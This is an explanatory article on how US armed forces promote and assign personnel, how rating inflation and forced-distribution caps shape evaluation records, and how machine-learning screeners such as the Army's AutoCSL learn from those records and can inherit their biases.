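# Proxy objectives and gaming when AI ranks soldiers for promotion and assignment

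## How armed forces choose whom to promote, and where a model comes in

Promotion moves members of an armed force to higher grades, and assignment places them in particular jobs, known as billets. Both draw almost entirely on people already in uniform. Unlike a company, which can hire managers from a competitor, an army has to find its colonels among its lieutenant colonels, because the services admit outsiders directly to higher officer grades mainly in professions such as medicine, law and the chaplaincy. The officers promoted today will therefore make up most of the candidates for senior command in ten or twenty years.

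For decades, senior officers have chosen whom to promote by reading files. Some forces now use software to score written evaluations, screen candidates or recommend postings. This software learns from past ratings and decisions made under the older process. One US Army officer's career shows where those records come from.

### From evaluation report to promotion

A captain might command a company of about a hundred soldiers. At regular intervals, the captain's superiors complete an evaluation report, a form with ratings and a short narrative. The rater, usually the immediate commander, describes how well the captain did the job. The senior rater, a higher superior, judges how well the captain would do in a bigger job. *New Officer Evaluation Report means fewer boxes, more accountability for raters* (Lopez, 2013) quotes Major General Rick Mustion, who then ran the Army's personnel command,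 as saying that "raters discuss performance, and senior raters discuss potential."

Under the U.S. Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025), the senior rater compares a captain with the other captains he or she rates now or has rated before, then ticks one of four boxes, from "Most Qualified" to "Not Qualified". Fewer than half may go in the top box. Because each senior rater compares only his or her own captains, a captain who would stand out in one brigade may look ordinary in another. The senior rater may rely on what the rater and the captain report as well as on personal observation. The Army calls reports "single time-and-place assessments" and expects boards to weigh the whole file.

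After roughly ten years of service, that file goes to a selection board, a panel of at least five officers who by law outrank the people they consider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*, a 2016 guide for the US Congress, the board ranks all the "fully qualified" officers from most to least qualified and recommends them in that order until it has filled the authorised promotions. The rest stay at their current rank, including officers the board thinks are fully capable of the next job.

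Congress intended this. When it passed the present system in 1980, the House Armed Services Committee wanted each grade to hold more officers fit for the next one than there were billets, so that the services could pick. The committee's expectations are still a useful guide to how steep the pyramid is:

| Promotion to | Years of service | Share of those considered who are promoted | Share of an entering cohort that gets this far |
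|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 9–11 | 80% | 65% |
| Lieutenant colonel | 15–17 | 70% | 41% |
| Colonel | 21–23 | 50% | 18% |

The last column leaves out people who resign or retire by choice, so the true shares are lower.

Under the "up or out" rule, officers must rise within a set time or leave. According to the National Academies' *Force Development, Utilization, and Retention*, the US Navy has used versions of the rule since 1916, and Congress extended it to all the services in 1947. A captain whom two successive promotion boards pass over normally has to leave, though the Army can keep some such officers if it needs them. Lieutenant colonels and colonels instead face mandatory retirement at fixed lengths of service. The Army has begun to loosen the rule in limited cases. Brown and Eggerton (2025), in *Army launches ‘adaptive promotion model’ pilot for officers*, describe a trial that gives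 military doctors and dentists up to five chances at each grade.

Promotion boards review records quickly. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, calculated that the Marine Corps board choosing colonels for fiscal year 2027 had six working days for 737 officers, or about 4.9 minutes a record. Officers in the main group under consideration got around twelve minutes each, including briefing, deliberation and voting. Another article in the magazine reports that Air Force board members have traditionally spent one to three minutes on each record.

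The board's list goes through the service secretary and the Secretary of Defense to the President, and officials can delay a promotion or remove a name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), members of Congress have questioned reported moves by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to block or delay promotions of generals and admirals. A personnel database of who was promoted therefore reflects both the board's judgement and whatever happened to its list afterwards.

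### Command and the next posting

Suppose that some years later the captain is a lieutenant colonel in line to command a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. Until the 1980s, brigade commanders and generals picked their own battalion commanders. A central board then took over the selection. The Modern War Institute at West Point calls the old arrangement nepotistic and says the board made selection fairer but still let some toxic leaders through.

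The Military Leader's *Battalion CSL Explained* (2015) describes the central process at that time. Board members scored the files of eligible officers, and their combined votes produced an order of merit list, which Task & Purpose describes as a "1 to X" ranking with the highest scorer at number one. The board worked down the list, considering the kinds of command each officer had requested, and named principals, who would get a command, and alternates, who might. After the board adjourned, Army personnel staff matched the chosen officers to specific battalions based on their skills, experience and preferences and the Army's needs.

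Ranking people requires one number per person, but matching them well to billets requires an estimate for every pair of person and billet, because the best officer for a training battalion may be a poor choice for a tank battalion. Most postings in a career are made by matching, and the services have wide freedom in making them. Since 2019 the Air Force has run assignments for officers up to lieutenant colonel through a web platform, the Talent Marketplace, with the stated aim of using volunteers as far as possible.

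### Enlisted promotion and assignment

Enlisted soldiers, who make up most of any force, advance by several methods. An older RAND study divides Army enlisted promotion into three tiers. Promotion is decentralised up to specialist (the fourth pay grade), semicentralised for sergeant and staff sergeant, and centralised above that. The middle tier combines a local board with a points total. The U.S. Army Reserve's *E5 in 5 Initiative*, a drive to promote more sergeants, tells specialists to check their promotion points worksheet and sets a normal minimum of 36 months' service. Such a worksheet is already a scoring formula, with weights that officials choose by hand. A machine-learning system would derive the weights from data.

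The Army has held central promotion boards for senior sergeants since 1969. It used to promote everyone a board selected, based on vacancies forecast about two years ahead. The U.S. Army's *Enlisted Centralized Selection Boards FAQ* acknowledges that this led to "literally hundreds of promotions for which no requirement existed". Starting in 2019, the Army began ranking all fully qualified sergeants in each specialty on a yearly order of merit list and promoting from the top as vacancies arose. It also planned to use the lists in assignment decisions, according to the U.S. Army's *G-1 Sends Enlisted Centralized Selection Boards*, so one ranking would serve several purposes. Enlisted members also face a form of "up or out", but each service sets its own limits on time in grade.

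### How a model learns from old files

Software that ranks soldiers for promotion and assignment mostly uses supervised learning, in which a program works out a rule from past examples with known outcomes. Each example has inputs and a label, which is the past outcome the model has to predict. For a promotion model, the inputs might be the number of top ratings in an officer's recent reports, the years spent in command and the words of the narratives, turned into numbers. The label might be whether a board selected that officer, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

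One simple and common model, logistic regression, computes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is an input, each w is the weight the model gives it, and b is a constant. Training repeatedly adjusts b and the weights to bring the scores for past officers as close as possible to their labels. In an invented example, training ends with b = −3, a weight of 1 for each top rating and 0.5 for each year in command. An officer with three top ratings and two years in command scores 0.73, while an officer with the same time in command and one top rating scores 0.27. Larger models have millions or billions of weights and can pick up subtler patterns, but they are also trained to match the labels.

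Someone has to set a cut-off before scores can be used to decide who goes forward. If the Army sent every file above 0.6 to a board and dropped the rest, the first officer would go forward and the second would not. A higher cut-off saves the board more time but loses more good people. Where to set it is a policy choice that can't be derived from the training data.

Developers usually hold back some of the old files and check the model's predictions against the labels on those. A model that agrees with 90% of past board decisions imitates boards well, but developers can't determine whether the boards chose well from any accuracy figure computed from those decisions.

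Later performance is hard to train a model on, because the Army sees how someone commands a battalion only if it gives that person a battalion. This is the problem of selective labels, and "up or out" makes it worse because many of those passed over leave the service. Even for officers who do command, the usual record of their performance is another evaluation report. So developers tend to use data that exists for everybody: ratings, board votes, promotions, and decisions to stay or leave. Any of these becomes a proxy objective when a system optimises it instead of what the Army actually wants.

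### The chain from performance to score

Between what the force wants to know and what such a model produces there are several steps:

future performance → a superior's opinion → the written report → the board's decision → the model's score

Error can enter at every step. The superior watches the captain run a company and has to guess how the same person would run a battalion or a planning staff. The superior then has to fit that opinion into a few boxes and lines of text, and a senior rater who has used up the allotted top ratings may have to give the second-highest to someone who deserves the highest. The board has only minutes for each file, and its cutoff depends on that year's vacancies. The model then learns from old board decisions and reproduces them imperfectly. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking their first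 star (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*). A model trained on earlier boards' decisions would have no examples of how boards use the new evaluation.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of the four links in the chain from future performance to final score has a correlation of 0.8, which would be high for judgements about people, and that the errors at different steps are unrelated. The final score would then correlate with future performance at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Officers who scored two standard deviations above average would, on average, perform only about 0.8 standard deviations above average in the job. A real file also holds reports from several superiors, whose unrelated errors partly cancel out. Errors that the superiors share do not cancel, however many reports the file contains.

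### Three faults that need different remedies

The label may record the wrong thing, in which case even a model that predicts it accurately has the wrong target. This is called a specification problem. For example, a label of 0 for "not selected" covers both officers the board thought unfit and officers it thought fit but had no room for. The Army's older enlisted promotions have a similar flaw, because they partly reflect a two-year-old forecast of vacancies. Training on more years of such records makes the model better at reproducing the old process, but not at predicting who will do the job well. Fixing the problem requires a different label, which may take years to collect.

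Even with a sound label, the inputs may include irrelevant information. In 2015 the items a command board reviewed still included an official photograph. Congress has since barred such photographs from the records that promotion boards see. A model trained on decisions made with the photographs can still reproduce their influence if something else in the file, such as a first name, provides similar clues. After removing an input, testers therefore have to check what the rest of the file reveals.

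The remaining fault lies in how people respond once they know or can guess what earns a high score. Some responses are welcome, as when soldiers train and get fitter because fitness counts. Gaming raises the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The Army already bans one form of gaming, "pooling", in which a unit protects the ratings of a favoured group by moving them under a more senior rater who is too distant to know their work. If a model rewarded certain phrases in the narrative, raters could supply them.

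The general principle is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while at the Bank of England. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote this wording and distinguish several ways the collapse can happen. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is looser, and the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was making a technical point, not opposing targets in general. The technical point is the useful one for promotion models. The regularity may be real, as Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Raters wrote the old files for human boards, so a model can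 pass every test on those files and start to fail only when raters begin writing for the model.

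## Rating inflation in officer evaluations and the attempts to cap it

Rating inflation is the drift of ratings towards the top of the scale until they no longer distinguish between officers. It can happen even when every rater means well. Suppose a senior rater ticks a middle box for an average captain, while raters elsewhere tick the top box for theirs. A board with a few minutes for each file will probably read the middle box as a warning. The senior rater can protect the captain only by ticking the top box too, which makes the next frank report from another unit look worse.

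An "up or out" promotion system raises the stakes of a weak report. An article on the Marine Corps (U.S. Naval Institute, 1987) described a common belief that one bad report would keep a reserve lieutenant from getting a regular commission, and that a captain without a consistently strong record would not make major. Raters who believed this had a reason to inflate their reports, whether or not it was true.

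### How far ratings had bunched

The Marine Corps replaced its evaluation report in 1999, mainly because of rating inflation. In *An Evaluation of the Fitness Report System for Marine Officers*, Clemens, Malone and colleagues (2012) examined a little over 8,000 officers with reports under both systems. Of these, 89% had received "outstanding" on every report between 1996 and 1998. That is a larger share than the Marine Corps can promote to major, so boards had to choose among officers with identical overall marks.

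The old marks still held some information about the other 11%. Under the new form, officers with a perfect record before 1999 averaged 0.48 points higher on a seven-point scale than officers with at least one lesser mark. Boards could use the inflated ratings to identify a weak minority, but not to rank everyone else.

Air Force enlisted ratings were also inflated. About 90% of airmen received five points out of five, a score so routine that it was nicknamed the "firewall 5", according to press coverage quoted in TaoSecurity's *Air Force Enlisted Ratings Remain Dysfunctional* (2015). The Air Force responded with a forced distribution, a rule that limits how many people a rater may place in the top category.

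From 1974, the Air Force let reviewers put at most 22% of officers in the top block for potential and 28% in the next. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Subtle Art of Evaluation* reports that the limit partly worked, but that the Air Force abandoned it after complaints. Officers below the cut could see how the limit hurt them, whereas nobody in particular felt harmed by inflation.

The Army once required raters to rank every officer in a pool, which went further than a cap. From July 1947, raters took pools of 12 to 40 officers, set aside the best and the worst, and repeated this with the rest until they had ranked the whole pool. In *Simulation-based analysis and optimization of the United States Army performance appraisal system*, Evans (2018) counts nine major revisions of the Army's system since then.

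### Where each service put the limit

The American services have settled on different remedies, and each leaves raters some room to be generous.

| Service | What the rule restrains | What raters can still give freely |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Top box, for under half of the officers of a grade | Praise in the narrative |
| Navy | The two strongest promotion recommendations | High grades on individual traits |
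| Marine Corps | No fixed quota; a formula compares each mark with the rater's other marks | High marks, which lose value if everyone gets them |
| Air Force | "Definitely promote" recommendations before a board | Praise and rankings in the narrative |

### The Army's cap and the promotion calendar

The U.S. Army's present limit was introduced in the late 1990s by the regulation *AR 623-105*. Fewer than half of the officers a senior rater assessed in a grade could come out "above center of mass", the old name for the top block. Headquarters compared the box ticked for each officer with the senior rater's profile, a running record of the boxes that rater had ticked for other officers of the same grade. It then printed a label over the box to show the board how the officer compared with the others.

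In 2014 the Army also limited how many top ratings an officer's immediate supervisor, called the rater, could give. According to a National Guard article on the change, raters could mark fewer than half of the officers in a grade as "excels", and the online form would enforce the limit over the rater's whole career.

The cap gave boards a way to distinguish between officers. Evans obtained Army data on majors competing for lieutenant colonel in 2015 and 2016, when promotion rates were the lowest in two decades. In 2015 the Army promoted 17.3% of those with two top blocks, 73.7% of those with three, and 96.9% of those with four. Small Wars Journal's *Loss of Confidence*, a critique of the system, calls the senior rater's tick the most important part of the report and probably the only one that mattered. The promotion figures come close to confirming this, but they can't show whether the officers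 with three top blocks were better than those with two.

Raters adapted by spending top blocks when they would count most. Evans found that a major's chance of getting one rose with every year in the grade:

| Year as a major | Share of reports with a top block |
|---|---|
| First | 36.8% |
| Second | 49.3% |
| Third | 51.2% |
| Fourth | 58.2% |
| Fifth | 71.9% |

Some of the rise may be real, since people get better at a job. It can't be explained by weaker officers leaving, because everyone in the data had stayed long enough to meet the board. Evans also reports that officers commonly receive an average rating just after a board has met, when that board can no longer see it, and growing experience would not cause such a drop.

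To estimate how much seniority counts, Evans built a simulation and adjusted the raters' behaviour until the results resembled the Army's data. In the versions that fitted, raters on average treated the best first-year major as equal to a fifth-year major at about the 29th percentile. This estimate is probably too high, because the simulation holds each officer's ability fixed and so counts any real improvement as favouritism towards senior officers.

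Ratings also seem to depend partly on which job an officer holds. Evans cites Kane's observation that officers in the posts their branch required for promotion often got strong reports as a rite of passage, while those waiting for such posts got average ones.

### Capping the recommendation instead of the report

The Navy separates the description of an officer from the recommendation to promote. The reporting senior grades seven traits from one to five and averages the grades, according to *Military Officer Performance* (2024), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The same person then picks one of five promotion recommendations, from "significant problems" to "early promote". The Navy limits only the top two, "must promote" and "early promote".

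When the Navy introduced this design, a sceptical officer writing for the U.S. Naval Institute (1996) noted that nothing in the instructions controlled the trait grades. The officer predicted that commanders who had to put deserving people in the plain "promotable" category would make up for it with straight 5.0s, and admitted feeling the same temptation. This was a forecast, not a measurement, but it follows from the rule. Where it comes true, the trait average stops separating officers and only the recommendation can distinguish them, though it depends partly on how many strong peers an officer happens to have.

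The Air Force applies its limit even later, on the Promotion Recommendation Form that a senior rater completes for each eligible officer before a board meets. The service limits how many officers can receive the strongest recommendation, "definitely promote". For years the annual reports had no comparable cap, so raters who wanted to single out an officer wrote a ranking into the text, such as "#2 of my 14 captains". Boards came to look for these rankings, and could read a report that praised an officer warmly but gave no ranking as a weak endorsement.

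A written ranking restores detail that a checked box loses, but the rater chooses the comparison group. A captain who ranks third of fourteen captains may also rank first of four flight commanders, and a rater who wants to help will write the second. Other phrases work as code, and a rater has to know the code to use it well. A board can learn more from a recommendation to send an officer to a selective school, or to give the officer a command soon, than from the praise around it.

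In a survey of Air Force officers described in *The Current Officer*, more than 22% named the supervisor's writing skill as their main concern, complaining that it had a bigger effect than performance. Another 16% named subjectivity and 13% named inflation, while almost 8% thought the recommendation form carried too much weight. Similarly, Marines told Clemens and colleagues that raters wanted to know what boards looked for and how much weight they gave to specific phrases.

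### The Marine Corps's sliding scale

The Marine Corps doesn't ration high marks. Instead it makes them worth less when a rater hands out many of them. The reporting senior, usually the officer's direct superior, grades 14 attributes from A to G, which count as one to seven points, and the form averages them. Once that superior has written at least three reports on officers of the same grade, a formula turns each average into a relative value between 80 and 100:

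relative value = 90 + 10 × (this report's average − rater's overall average) / (rater's highest average − rater's overall average)

Any result below 80 becomes 80. A strict rater might have an overall average of 3.6 and a highest mark of 4.4. A captain who gets 4.0 from this rater has a relative value of 95. A generous rater might have an overall average of 4.8 and a highest mark of 5.2, and a captain who gets 4.6 from this rater has a relative value of only 85. The board can see that the captain with the lower raw mark got the better report.

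Clemens and colleagues tested the system on all officer reports from January 1999 to August 2011. Average marks within each rank rose by at most about 0.4 points up to 2003, fell from 2004 to 2008 and then stayed roughly level. The averages for captains and lieutenants ended only slightly above where they started. The new marks also predicted later marks and agreed with other signs of quality, such as class standing at the Marine Corps's school for new officers. This is the best evidence that any of the four remedies held inflation down for a decade.

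However, the spread of marks shrank at every rank. Raters have to justify any grade above E in writing, and so averages rarely went much above five. Meanwhile, the lowest averages gradually rose. Raters who had already evaluated a few lieutenant colonels seemed reluctant to give another less than 4.5 and would have had trouble justifying more than 5.2.

The formula magnifies whatever differences remain. Raising one attribute by one letter adds 1/14, or about 0.07, to the average. If the rater's highest mark is one point above the overall average, that increase adds 0.7 to the relative value. If the gap has shrunk to 0.3, it adds 2.4. Raters know that boards look mainly at the average and the relative value, and Clemens and colleagues heard that raters were likely to adjust individual attributes until they reached the average they wanted.

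Raters also learned to start low. The median report average was 4.31 for the first report a superior wrote on any lieutenant colonel and 4.92 for the seventh. Officers generally got 0.1 to 0.2 points less on their first report from a new superior, which Marines call a "room to grow" mark. Part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of a new job. But instructors were teaching new lieutenants that a Marine's marks "should be" rising under the same superior, and they did not clearly distinguish better performance from more generous rating.

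A report's relative value can change after the report is finished, because the formula compares it with every report the superior writes later, including those on the same officer. If a captain earns a new high mark in the second year under the same superior, the relative value of the first year's report falls.

The reviewing officer, the next superior up, places each Marine on a scale of one to eight. The form shows the intended distribution as a "Christmas tree", with few people at the top. No formula or quota enforces this distribution, and the average lieutenant colonel received a six, a mark meant for "one of the few exceptionally qualified Marines".

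### Two senior raters and twenty captains

A cap on top ratings can misplace people even when raters judge perfectly and have no favourites. Suppose two Army senior raters have just begun rating captains, and each has ten. Each must give the top block to fewer than half of them, so to four at most. If seven of the ten best captains serve under the first rater and three under the second, the first has to leave three of the best out of the top block, while the second can give one to a captain outside the best ten.

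| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Strong captains with a top block | 4 | 3 |
| Strong captains without one | 3 | 0 |
| Weaker captains with a top block | 0 | 1 |
| Weaker captains without one | 3 | 6 |

The first rater runs out of top blocks with three strong captains left to rate. The second has one top block left over and gives it to a weaker captain. Raters don't have to use their full allowance, but one who wants to help a subordinate has little reason not to. If one person had rated all twenty captains, the limit would have allowed nine top blocks, and only one of the ten best captains would have gone without.

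If the Army divided twenty captains at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Evans did a similar calculation for 100 officers, 40 of them deserving a top block, in ten pools of ten. A rater would have exactly four deserving officers 26.4% of the time and more than four 36.1% of the time. Good officers also gather in sought-after units, which makes real groups more uneven than random ones.

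Suppose a developer trains a model to predict who gets a top block. Both raters gave one to 40% of their captains, so the raw rates are the same in both units, although one has more than twice as many strong captains as the other. If the developer adds scores from a reliable test of ability, the data will show that four out of seven high scorers got a top block in the stronger unit, compared with three out of three in the weaker one. To fit those results, the model has to lower its prediction for captains in the stronger unit.

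If the top block is an input instead, that input is the same for the three strong captains who missed out and the nine weaker ones without a top block. The US Army's algorithm for screening command candidates uses the boxes ticked by both the rater and the senior rater, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion commander*, so this kind of error can occur in a working system.

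If the first rater chooses which four of the seven strong captains to reward by who is about to meet a board, a model trained on those ratings learns to favour officers close to a board. On Evans's figures for majors, a model given only the year in grade would assign a first-year major a 37% chance of a top block and a fifth-year major a 72% chance. This bias does little harm when a board compares officers who have all reached the same point, but it matters much more when the same score helps to fill a billet for which first-year and fifth-year majors both compete.

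A captain's label also depends on the rater's history. Suppose the first senior rater had already rated 30 captains and given only 12 top blocks. Ten more captains would bring the total to 40 and the limit to 19, leaving seven top blocks, enough for all seven strong captains. Their work would be the same, but their labels would differ because the rater had given few top blocks to other people years before. Adding the rater's profile to the inputs would help the model predict the label without adding any information about the captain.

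Reports from several raters even out some of this luck. In Evans's simulation, officers who changed rating pools more often had somewhat more accurate records. More reports can't correct for raters' habit of favouring officers who are close to a promotion board, because most raters share it.

### For and against forced distribution

The best argument for a limit is what happened without one. When 89% of officers are rated outstanding in every report, a board has to choose on something else, perhaps reputation or a photograph. Economists also have a general argument, which *Tournament-Based Performance Evaluation and Systematic Misallocation* (McEntire, 2025) traces to Lazear and Rosen's 1981 work. When an employer can't easily measure what each person produces but can see who did better than whom, rewarding relative performance can give people good reasons to work. Much military work in peacetime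 fits this description. A limit also makes it easier for raters to refuse someone a top rating, because they can put some of the blame on the rule.

McEntire nevertheless argues against forced ranking, using a simulated company of 994 engineers in 142 teams of seven. Each team had to name its best member for promotion. Even though managers saw ability perfectly, 32% of the choices for promotion or dismissal were wrong when teams were assigned at random, meaning the person was not in the company's true top or bottom 15%. When strong engineers clustered under good managers, the figure was 53%. The rule was therefore hardest on the managers who had built the best teams. Similarly, an army commander who trains captains well would have to mark more of them down.

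Even the clustered case did much better than chance, since a random draw would miss the top 15% about 85% of the time. McEntire therefore goes too far in calling such results indistinguishable from random allocation. The Army's system is also more forgiving, because nearly half of officers may get the top block, the average pool of majors in Evans's data had 15 officers, and a board sees several years of reports. In Evans's simulation of that system, about 58% of officers received the number of top blocks their ability warranted. About 21% received too few and 21% too many, nearly all of them by only one. But in 2015 a difference of one top block could separate a 17% chance of promotion from a 74% chance.

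The hardest trade-off is over the size of the rating pool. Large pools make the cap fairer, but a senior rater with many officers knows each of them less well. When Evans cut the average pool from 15 officers to five, the share of officers with two top blocks who deserved more than two rose from 21% to 34%. The Army has banned "pooling" under distant superiors, accepting some of the error that comes with small groups so that raters know the people they rate.

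Limits on top ratings may also harm teamwork and drive away good people who miss the top category. McEntire cites 2025 field research in which such limits led high achievers to quit. Microsoft dropped forced ranking in 2013, and General Electric, which had made the practice famous, moved away from it over the decade to 2015, though some technology firms have recently revived it under other names. The Army considered identifying the top 10% and 30% on its 2014 form but decided against it, to avoid what SoldiersSpot, an unofficial site for soldiers, describes as an overly competitive environment.

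A company can abolish rankings and let managers decide, but armed forces can do this less easily because "up or out" requires them to choose between officers at every grade. If ratings aren't capped, the promotion board has to compare the officers, and it can see every file but has only minutes for each. A cap shifts the comparison to raters, who know their own people but not how strong other units are. A cap of about half seems a reasonable compromise for sorting officers into broad groups over several reports, but it's a poor basis for an exact ranking because officers on either side of the line may differ only in where and when they served.

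### Redesigns up to 2026

Recent redesigns have changed the forms more than the incentives. In 2022 the Air Force moved to plain narrative statements and four proficiency levels, judged against ten leadership qualities. Its reviewers check reports for inappropriate comments or recommendations. The Space Force, which had used Air Force forms since 2019, began building its own Guardian Appraisal around duty performance and the service's values. The U.S. Army's *DA PAM 623-3* (2026), which explains how to complete the service's evaluation reports, still provides for rater and senior rater profiles.

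The Joint Warfighter Evaluation of September 2026, which Oliverio reported, is for officers who have already passed several rounds of selection, so most will have excellent files. It will help boards only if its assessors are willing to mark some of these officers lower than others.

In 2024, GAO recommended that all four services it reviewed develop a plan to evaluate their rating systems, and the Defense Department generally agreed with its recommendations. Nineteen promotion board members told GAO that evaluation reports gave them enough information to decide whom to recommend. Some of the 31 other officers it interviewed disagreed, saying that misused or overused narrative could hide where an officer needed to improve.

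## The US Army's algorithm for screening command candidates

In 2023 the US Army's Human Resources Command used an algorithm called AutoCSL to do the first review of officers' files and decide which officers to invite to compete for battalion command in fiscal year 2025. CSL stands for "centralized selection list", the Army's list of officers for command.

The idea came from a complaint about duplicated work. According to DefenseScoop, Al Eggerton, a senior official in the Army's personnel directorate, was running one board to choose the invitees and then an assessment that included a second board. He asked whether automation could spare senior officers one of the two boards. Colonel Kristin Saling, head of the command's Innovation Cell, brought in Major Tom Malejko, a data scientist who specialised in text.

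The team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night and sent the order of merit list to the Army's branches, the communities officers belong to, such as infantry, armor and military intelligence. The branches checked the list on Friday morning, and a general had an approved version by about two that afternoon. The process took about 18 hours, compared with up to eight weeks when senior officers travelled to Fort Knox in Kentucky to read the files. AutoCSL produced roughly as many invitations as people had in earlier years, and Army leaders made only slightly more than a dozen substitutions.

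AutoCSL controlled entry to an assessment that tested officers directly, but it didn't choose commanders. A weak officer with a flattering file could still fail the assessment, while a strong officer with a low score never reached it unless somebody asked for an override. Leaving out a good candidate is therefore the more serious mistake for this kind of screen, and selective labels also make it harder to detect.

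### Three inputs and many decision trees

Malejko's team gave the algorithm three items from each evaluation report: the box ticked by the rater, the box ticked by the senior rater, and the senior rater's narrative. Malejko said board members mainly look at these three. The team removed the other fields. It kept each officer's branch, race and gender out of training but stored them to check the scores for bias afterwards.

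If two reports have the same boxes ticked, their scores can differ only because of the wording of the narrative, which is usually short. A former officer quoted in Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* said the senior rater's comments averaged 18 words. Boards generally looked at five reports, the officer said, so they chose commanders on "the equivalent of two tweets." In a text this short, one unfamiliar phrase can make up a large part of the wording the algorithm scores.

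The algorithm is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. In an invented example, the first question might be whether the senior rater ticked the top box, and the second whether the narrative recommends the officer for early command. A report with two yeses might get 5.1 points, and a report with two noes 3.9. Training sets the questions and scores to fit past examples as closely as possible.

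A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the data. A random forest builds many trees, each from a different random sample of past reports and usually with a random subset of the possible questions at each step, and averages their scores. If three trees give a report 4.5, 5.0 and 4.6, the forest gives it 4.7. Averaging mostly removes chance patterns that affect only a few trees, while keeping patterns that run through all the data.

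Saling said that this model was "neck-and-neck" in accuracy with some more complex ones. Malejko preferred it because the staff could examine why it had given a particular score, which also helped win over senior leaders. That is a sensible reason to choose a simple model for decisions about careers, but an analyst can learn from this kind of explanation only that a phrase raised a score.

### What the 96.4% measures

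Malejko's team trained AutoCSL on about 300,000 past evaluations. The algorithm then scored 96.4% of individual evaluations within half a point of the human score.

The label is the score that human reviewers gave, so the figure measures how well the algorithm imitates reviewers, not whether the candidates later succeed as battalion commanders.

The figure is also hard to judge as a measure of imitation, because Malejko gave neither the length of the scale nor the spread of human scores. If 85% of human scores lay within half a point of the average, a program that gave every report the average score would reach 85% agreement without distinguishing between candidates. The natural comparison is with how often two experienced officers agree. AutoCSL's 96.4% would be excellent if they came within half a point of each other on 90% of reports, but rather poor if they did so on 99%.

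Agreement matters most near the cut-off, where a small difference decides who gets an invitation. An overall agreement percentage also includes the reports of officers far above or below the cut-off, for whom an error of half a point would not affect the decision.

*Using natural language processing to increase prediction and reduce subgroup* (2023) covers a selection process in which a board scored applicants and software scored their written material. The software's scores predicted later performance in job training, even after controlling for the board's scores. This is good evidence that short written narratives can contain information that boards miss. However, job training is very different from commanding a battalion, and the Army has not released a similar comparison for AutoCSL.

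### Eight reports in one file

AutoCSL scores single reports, but the Army invites people, each of whom has several. Suppose an officer's file holds eight reports and the algorithm's errors on them are independent, so that a mistake on one makes a mistake on another no more likely. The chance that all eight scores fall within half a point of the human score is:

0.964⁸ ≈ 0.746

About one file in four would therefore contain at least one score that is off by more than half a point. With five reports, the share would fall to about one in six.

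Averaging the scores in a file reduces the effect of errors on individual reports, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the algorithm scores one of eight reports 0.6 points too low and the rest exactly right, the file's average drops by only 0.075 points.

An error that affects every report in the same direction doesn't shrink in this way. If the random errors follow a bell curve and 96.4% of them lie within half a point, their standard deviation, a measure of typical size, is about 0.24 points. Suppose the algorithm also takes 0.2 points off every report from one branch because of how raters there write.

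| Source of error | Typical size in one report | Typical size in the average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| A branch's wording | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two errors look similar in a single report, but over a whole file the error from wording is more than twice as large as the other. If candidates' file averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, losing 0.2 points would move an officer from the 70th percentile to about the 51st, and the officer could easily miss an invitation as a result.

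This would barely change the agreement rate. About 89% of the branch's reports would still be within half a point of the human score. If the branch supplied one report in twenty, agreement across the whole Army would fall by about a third of a percentage point, and a developer who watched only that number would probably not notice a problem.

### The missing military intelligence officers

In one year, the algorithm left military intelligence officers off the invitation list, and people had to add more than 30 officers back, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. Major General Hope Rampy, who commanded Human Resources Command, described the error in October 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army. Rampy blamed the wording of evaluation reports in certain branches.

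Rampy didn't explain the mechanism further, but a random forest could easily behave this way. For example, if strong infantry reports often praise the "best company commander" in a battalion, while strong intelligence reports praise an officer's analysis or staff work, a tree that splits on "best company commander" will group the strong intelligence reports with the weak infantry reports. Other trees trained on the same 300,000 evaluations will tend to make similar splits, so averaging them won't help.

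Leaving an officer's branch out of the inputs does not prevent this and may make it worse, because without it the model can't learn that the same words carry different weight in different branches. But a model given the branch could learn any preference that past reviewers had for infantry or armor officers.

Analysts can use the stored branch data to check whether the algorithm scores any branch higher or lower than human raters do. They can subtract the human score from the algorithm's score for each report and average the differences within each branch. With a few hundred reports, an average gap of 0.2 points in one branch would stand out. But this check needs human scores for recent reports, and the Army built the software so that senior officers could stop producing them for this selection.

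Malejko planned to retrain the model each autumn on the latest reports, partly so that it would learn the names of new kinds of unit. This raises the same difficulty, because new text alone can't teach a model how much the new words should count toward a score. Unless people score at least a sample of the new reports, the model will learn from human judgements that get older every year.

Rampy said that retraining had improved the algorithm every year. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the number of officers the algorithm wrongly excluded fell from more than 30 in one early year to fewer than five a year. The timing is unclear because Rampy spoke of four years of use by late 2025, whereas DefenseScoop described the 2023 run, with its dozen or so substitutions, as the first. If the algorithm left out the intelligence officers after 2023, the number of corrections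 rose before it fell.

### Who would notice a smaller group?

The military intelligence officers had the advantage of belonging to a group with its own staff. In the 2023 procedure, each branch saw the list before the invitations went out. If a branch expects several dozen invitations and most of its best people are missing from the list, its staff will ask why.

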